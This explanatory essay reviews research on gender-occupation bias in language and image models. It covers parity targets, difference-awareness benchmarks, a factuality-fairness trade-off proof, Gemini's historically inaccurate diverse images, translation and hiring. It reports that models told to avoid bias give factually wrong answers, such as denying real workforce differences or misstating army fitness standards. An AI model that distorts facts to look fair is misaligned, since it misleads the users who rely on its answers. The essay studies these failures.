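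Arabi and colleagues, however, report that supervised training on the target probabilities damaged their model's general abilities, while their reinforcement learning method largely preserved them. Jo also found harm after training a model to match the answers that 100 people gave to questions from the game show *Family Feud*. The model still answered unrelated questions coherently, but it lost its ability to write creatively. Multiple-choice tests would not reveal such a loss, so a developer whose users ask for stories needs to check the stories' quality as well as their characters' gender.

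## Which target suits which task

Pairwise parity and distributional parity each apply one standard to every request about an occupation. But someone who asks how many engineers are women wants something different from someone who asks for a story about an engineer or for help in hiring one. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, offer a way to separate such requests. They divide tests of bias into three kinds:

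- Descriptive tests concern the world as it is and have a factual answer, such as which gender is overrepresented in an occupation.
- Normative tests concern how to treat people, such as whom to hire. The right answer depends on values, which the test's designers need to state.
- Correlation tests measure which groups a model links with which roles, without settling whether it should reflect the world as it is or as it should be. A typical one compares how a model continues "The woman worked as" and "The man worked as".

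Most tests of gender and occupation, including Bartl and colleagues' templates, are correlation tests, which don't include a standard for judging the result. The parity targets provide one. Pairwise parity and the equal reference disregard the real workforce, while the real-world reference copies it. Descriptive and normative questions don't need a parity target because they come with their own standard.

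Classifying a benchmark as a correlation test or a normative one takes judgement. Wang and colleagues treat CrowS-Pairs, which pairs more stereotyped sentences with less stereotyped ones, as a correlation test, because a single stereotyped sentence may only reflect the world. They treat a test of AI-written reference letters as normative, because a letter has a definite use and similar candidates should get similar letters. They accept that reasonable people could classify both differently.

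### Tests that reward ignoring groups

Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 earlier fairness benchmarks for language models and counted 32 that a model could pass by treating all groups alike. Their table splits three benchmarks into parts, so the 32 are actually out of 40 entries, which is still 80%. None of the benchmarks tested whether a model knows which groups are underrepresented in which occupations.

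They therefore wrote eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. Four sets are descriptive and cover religion, occupations, US law and asylum, while four are normative and cover harmful assumptions, offensive phrases, affirmative action and cultural appropriation. The right answer distinguishes between two groups in half of each set's questions and treats them alike in the other half.

Each model gets two scores. Difference awareness is the share of questions in the first half for which the model picks the right group. Contextual awareness is the number of those correct picks divided by the sum of that number and the number of times the model singles out a group in the second half. If a model gets 600 of the first 1,000 questions right and wrongly singles out a group in 200 of the second 1,000, its scores are 0.60 and 600/800 = 0.75. Guessing gives one third on both.

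In tests of ten models in late 2024, GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B scored at least 0.95 on two established fairness benchmarks but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models scored higher on contextual awareness but not on difference awareness.

When Wang and colleagues gave three of the larger models four instructions to avoid bias, difference awareness fell in nearly every case. Some models that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation now answered that neither gender was. In January 2025, the researchers also asked Claude whether the army could require more push-ups of John than of Mary, and told it not to rely on gender stereotypes. Claude replied that both had to meet the same standards, which they consider legally inaccurate. When instructed to pay more attention to group differences, the models also singled out groups in cases where they should have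 treated everyone alike.

Fine-tuning towards equal shares could carry the same risk. Jiang and colleagues trained models with questions such as "What is the gender of the [occupation]?", which is close to a question about the workforce. Both their team and Shrestha and Srinivasan ran general benchmarks afterwards, but these would not show whether a model had started to get workforce figures wrong.

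### Missing knowledge or a default rule

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* that models that show low difference awareness often do recognize relevant differences between groups, but fall back on a simpler rule of treating everyone alike. To test this, they have the model first decide whether group membership matters in the situation, and then answer the question.

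They tried this on the four normative sets with ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, and compared it with four other ways of prompting. The two-step prompt gave the highest difference awareness in 28 of the 40 combinations of model and question set. But the averages over the ten models show a weakness:

| Question set | Difference awareness, direct → two-step | All questions answered correctly, direct → two-step |
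|---|---|---|
| harmful assumptions | 33% → 52% | 29% → 40% |
| offensive phrases | 24% → 53% | 60% → 72% |
| affirmative action | 57% → 85% | 55% → 55% |
| cultural appropriation | 43% → 54% | 65% → 64% |

In the first two sets, the models improved overall. On affirmative action, they gained 28 points on the questions that call for a distinction and lost 28 on those that don't. This happened because, in the first step, eight of the ten models classified group membership as relevant in more than 96% of the affirmative action questions, although it was relevant in only half. Their default rule had changed, but they were no better at telling the two kinds of question apart.

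In seven of the models, Zhang and colleagues also identified neurons that responded to the label "equal treatment" or "difference". With ordinary prompts, the equal-treatment neurons were the more active group in over 70% of situations in six of these models. This fits their explanation, but they left out the descriptive sets, so their results do not explain why an instruction to avoid bias can make a model's answer contradict a statistic.

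Newer models still have the problem. When the researchers asked GPT-5.6 Luna to answer the affirmative action questions a second time, its difference awareness fell from 77% to an average of 25% across three versions of the request. Two versions asked it to avoid bias and the third only repeated the question. A developer therefore can't rely on a general instruction to be fair, or on the model's own judgement of which requests call for equal treatment.

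### The trade-off between factuality and fairness

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) proved that a model cannot be fully factual and fully even-handed on the same questions (*FACT-OR-FAIR*, later retitled *Where Fact Ends and Fairness Begins*). They collected 19 US statistics, such as unemployment and life expectancy, and wrote two kinds of question about each. Objective questions ask which gender or race has the highest or lowest rate. Subjective questions describe a situation involving several invented people and ask the model to choose one of them. In one example, a teacher has to say which of four pupils is most likely to get good enough marks for university.

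The factuality score is the share of answers that match the statistics. The fairness score has two parts. The first, E, is the entropy of the answers divided by its maximum, so it is 1 when a model picks every group equally often. The second, K, is exp(−KL divergence) between a model's answers to the "highest" and "lowest" versions of a question, so it is 1 when the two sets of answers have the same mix. The parts combine as:

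fairness = E + K − E × K

A model that answers "male" to everything has E = 0 but K = 1, so it gets a perfect fairness score. Huang and colleagues accept this because such a model never distinguishes between the groups.

The proof concerns only the entropy part:

1. Suppose a question has k possible answers, and the model gives the correct one in a share a of its replies. The other k − 1 answers divide the remaining 1 − a between them.
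2. To find the highest possible entropy, maximize −Σ p ln p over the wrong answers, subject to Σ p = 1 − a. With a Lagrange multiplier λ, the derivative for each wrong answer is −(ln p + 1) + λ.
3. Setting this to zero gives p = exp(λ − 1), which is the same for every wrong answer. Each therefore gets (1 − a) / (k − 1).
4. Adding the term for the correct answer and dividing by the maximum entropy, ln k, gives:

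highest possible E = −[a ln a + (1 − a) ln((1 − a) / (k − 1))] / ln k

With two genders, the limit is 1 when a model is right 50% of the time, 0.81 at 75%, 0.47 at 90% and 0 at 100%.

This trade-off holds within one set of questions, and a model can avoid it by treating objective and subjective questions differently. On the objective questions about gender, GPT-4o had a factuality score of 96%, which limits E to about 0.26. Its fairness score on those questions was 3%, which is appropriate because they have one right answer. On the subjective questions, its fairness score was 98%. Similarly, a model can answer that 92% of dental assistants are women and still write stories in which half of them are men.

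The separation isn't perfect. When a subjective question also stated which gender had the highest rate, GPT-4o picked someone of that gender 66% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Mentioning labour statistics before asking for a story may therefore change the mix of characters.

The conflict is unavoidable when the same output has to be both a factual record and a balanced picture. For dental assistants, the two references are 42 percentage points apart, so a model's distances from them always add up to at least 42 points, and aiming for a blend of the two only changes how that error is divided.

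### Diversity in historical scenes

If a developer wants varied people in every image, a picture of a historical event has to be both diverse and historically accurate. *Beyond Overcorrection* (2025) recounts that Google designed Gemini's image model to promote demographic diversity, and that the model produced racially diverse Wehrmacht soldiers and Vikings, as well as female popes. Google suspended image generation in Gemini on February 23, 2024, after users complained about such pictures. Unlike a request for a picture of a dental assistant, a request for a picture of a pope doesn't leave the gender open.

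*The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect in other image generators. Its benchmark, DoFaiR, has 756 entries, of which 156 test gender and 600 test race. Each entry is about one group of participants in a historical event. GPT-4o used Wikipedia passages to label who took part, and two people checked a sample and found about 93% of the labels correct.

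The researchers asked for an image of each group, used a classifier to label the faces, and compared the result with the record. They then repeated the request with an added instruction about diversity, such as a reminder that anyone could be a participant "irrespective of their genders". The table shows the results for DALL-E 3 with this instruction. "Correct" means that the image correctly includes or leaves out a gender or race:

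| Measure | Plain request | With diversity instruction | With diversity instruction and retrieved facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genders correct | 78% | 70% | 79% |
| Average number of extra genders per image | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Races correct | 65% | 56% | 69% |

For the last column, a language model read Wikipedia passages about the event and added instructions about who had taken part. These instructions more than made up for the loss of accuracy. Only dropping the diversity instruction would still leave many errors, since the plain requests also produced inaccurate images.

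Wan and colleagues also tested a second instruction and Stable Diffusion, another image generator. They report that the instructions lowered accuracy by 11% overall. However, the two generators' published gender results with the second instruction are identical to the last digit, which suggests a copying error.

Newer image models have problems even without such instructions. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić (2025), in *Synthetic History*, collected 30,000 images of everyday activities from the 17th to the 21st century and compared the mix of people in them with GPT-4o's estimates of a plausible mix. FLUX.1, one of three open models tested, generally showed too many men, even in scenes of cooking and dining. But it showed too many women in scenes of education in the 17th and 18th centuries. The estimates are a rough standard, off by an average of almost five points in the three areas where the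 researchers could check them against historical data.

Google's newer image models may err in the other direction. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) reports that Imagen 4 Fast overrepresents white people by 20% in pictures of present-day occupations, compared with US census data. That result is about race in present-day settings, so it doesn't show whether Google's current models get the gender of historical figures right.

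### Verdicts on six tasks

Neither target suits every request, and for some requests neither is any use. These are the verdicts for six tasks, with the reasons below:

| Task | What the model should do | Suitable target |
|---|---|---|
| a question about workforce shares | give the official figure every time | neither |
| a synthetic population for research | match the population under study | real-world reference |
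| one story | follow the request, otherwise choose freely | none for the single story |
| a hundred textbook stories | plan an even mix within each occupation | equal reference |
| translation from a language without gendered pronouns | use the context, then offer both versions, write "they" or ask | neither |
| ranking job applicants | score applications that differ only in gender alike | neither |

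### A question about workforce shares

If a user asks whether most dental assistants in the United States are women, the answer is yes. A model that answered "yes" 92% of the time, to match the share of women in the labour table, would be wrong in 8% of its replies, and one that answered "yes" and "no" equally often would be wrong in half. A model should give the correct figure in every reply, with the year and country.

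Readers who see only the figure may conclude that men are unsuited to the job. That is a good reason to add what researchers know about the causes, but not to change the figure. Wang and colleagues suggest that models look up facts in a reliable source before answering, which would also help with figures that change every year.

### A synthetic population for research

The real-world reference suits a researcher who tests a staff survey on invented dental assistants, provided that the statistics describe the population under study. A survey of applicants, for example, would need the share of women among applicants. In a small group, fixing the number of women and men is safer than drawing each person's gender at random. For a group of 50, 46 women and four men would match the labour table, whereas random draws would have a 1.5% chance of producing no men.

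Even here, there is a good case against matching the labour table, because four men are too few to show whether men answer the survey differently. The researcher could instead generate 25 women and 25 men and weight their answers. Each woman would count 0.92 / 0.50 = 1.84 times and each man 0.08 / 0.50 = 0.16 times. The weighted results would describe the real workforce, although the generated group matches the equal reference. The final estimate should therefore use the real-world reference, but the researcher can choose the make-up of the generated group to suit the comparison.

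### One story

A target for a distribution can only be checked across many stories. If the user gives the character a name, a pronoun or any other sign of gender, the model should follow it. If the user asks for "a typical dental clinic" with ten assistants, "typical" is a request for realistic proportions, so about nine should be women.

When the request doesn't specify a gender, the model can avoid specifying one too, for example by writing in the first person. This works in a short piece but can become awkward in a long one. The model can also ask, although most people who want a bedtime story would probably prefer not to be asked. Wang and colleagues count storytelling as a correlation task and favour designs that let users make such choices.

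If the model picks a character's gender, its developer still has to decide on the mix of genders across all users. A roughly even split is a reasonable default, because a story isn't a claim about the workforce. Ordinary software could pick the gender at random before the model starts writing, since training has so far failed to control gender in stories.

Every model has some gender mix in its outputs, so leaving it alone means accepting whatever mix the training happened to produce. This is true even though no user asked for a balanced mix and no single reader will notice it.

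### A hundred textbook stories

The mix of genders matters more when the same pupils read all the stories. Suppose a publisher wants a school reader with 25 occupations and four stories about each. If it chose each character's gender independently with equal odds, the chance that all four characters in an occupation had the same gender would be 2 × 0.5⁴ = 12.5%, so about three of the 25 occupations would have only women or only men. The publisher should instead plan two women and two men for each occupation, which is easy because it can see the whole set.

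The equal reference suits a children's book better than the real-world one if the book is meant to show children what they could become. If the book has four stories about dental assistants and follows the real-world share of men, which is 8%, a pupil might never read about a male dental assistant.

The most serious objection to an even split is that these pupils see the whole distribution, so it could give them a false idea of who does these jobs. In the image search experiments, participants' beliefs shifted only slightly, but they were not children who read a hundred stories over a school year. The publisher could reduce the risk by printing the actual shares in a lesson about work. If that were not enough, a blend of the two references would be a fair compromise. This recommendation is therefore less certain than the one for workforce questions, and it depends on the subject. A chapter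 on a historical event should follow the historical record, and a casebook for medical students should usually reflect who gets a disease.

### Translation from a language without gendered pronouns

The Turkish sentence "o bir doktor" can mean "he is a doctor" or "she is a doctor". The translator should first look for evidence of the doctor's gender in the rest of the text, such as a name or a mention of the doctor's husband or wife. If there is none, matching either reference would still give some people the wrong pronoun.

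The system has three better options. It can show both translations, as Google Translate has done for this sentence, and let the user choose. It can write "they are a doctor", which leaves the gender unspecified, or ask the user who the person is. Showing both translations works well for a single sentence, but a neutral pronoun is better for a text that someone needs immediately.

These options have limits. A document about ten people of unknown gender has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations of "he" and "she", so the system would have to offer a choice for each person instead of full alternative versions. "They" can seem to refer to several people or to someone non-binary. In French, changing the pronoun isn't enough, because many job titles are gendered too. A translator in a live conversation may have no time to ask. If the system has to pick one gender, it should mark the choice as a guess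 and make it easy to correct.

English pronouns can be ambiguous. In "The engineer told the nurse that she had made a mistake", "she" could be either person. A model that relied on labour statistics would usually resolve "she" to the nurse. If the sentence comes from an accident report, the model should flag the ambiguity or request clarification, because a plausible guess could harm someone who did nothing wrong.

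### Ranking job applicants

Hiring shows most clearly why the share of women in the output can be the wrong thing to control. Suppose 70 women and 30 men apply for ten jobs as dental assistants. Matching the labour table would mean hiring nine women and one man, giving each woman a 13% chance on average and each man 3%. Equal shares would mean hiring five of each, giving each woman a 7% chance and each man 17%. Neither rule takes the applicants' qualifications into account.

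A better standard is equal treatment of individuals:

score(x, woman) = score(x, man), for every application x

Here x stands for everything in the application except gender. An employer can test whether gender affects the model's score by changing the name and pronouns in an application and checking whether the score changes. Pairwise parity also compares a male and a female version, but it concerns the probabilities of words and doesn't guarantee that a model will judge two people alike.

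Equal treatment also requires more than random choice. Huang and colleagues count a model as fair if it chooses among invented people at random. An employer who hired at random would treat women and men alike but ignore their qualifications.

Random variation complicates the test, because a model may write different things about the same person each time. Dwivedi-Yu, Dwivedi and Schick (2024), in *FAIRPAIR*, deal with this by comparing two groups of texts. They had models continue sentences such as "John is a man, working as a doctor" and the same sentences about Jane. They then changed John to Jane in the first group, so that both groups were about the same person, and calculated:

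bias score = B² / (V₁ × V₂)

B is the average difference between texts from different groups, and V₁ and V₂ are the average differences between texts within each group. A score of 1 means the groups differ no more than repeated texts about the same person do. If B is 0.6 and V₁ and V₂ are both 0.5, the score is 0.36 / 0.25 = 1.44.

In five of the six models tested, the texts about John and Jane differed more than random variation could explain. The texts about John contained more words about ability at work, money and technology, while those about Jane more often mentioned family, hobbies and kindness. The models are old (the newest are LLaMA-13B and InstructGPT), and the task was not hiring. But a recruiter who uses a model to summarize applications could face the same problem, and counting the women and men on the shortlist would not reveal it.

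The strongest argument against relying on equal treatment is that it can leave existing disadvantages in place. A hiring model may give identical scores when only the name changes and still mark down every applicant with a career break. If more women than men have taken such breaks to raise children, women will do worse on average. An employer should also compare how often equally qualified women and men reach the shortlist. A gap doesn't prove discrimination, but it is a reason to check whether the model penalizes something that has little to do with the job.

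In their affirmative action questions, Wang and colleagues go further and assume that underrepresented groups deserve extra help to enter well-paid occupations. Many people dispute this, but some of the questions concern measures such as extra career services, which an employer can offer without changing how it scores applications.
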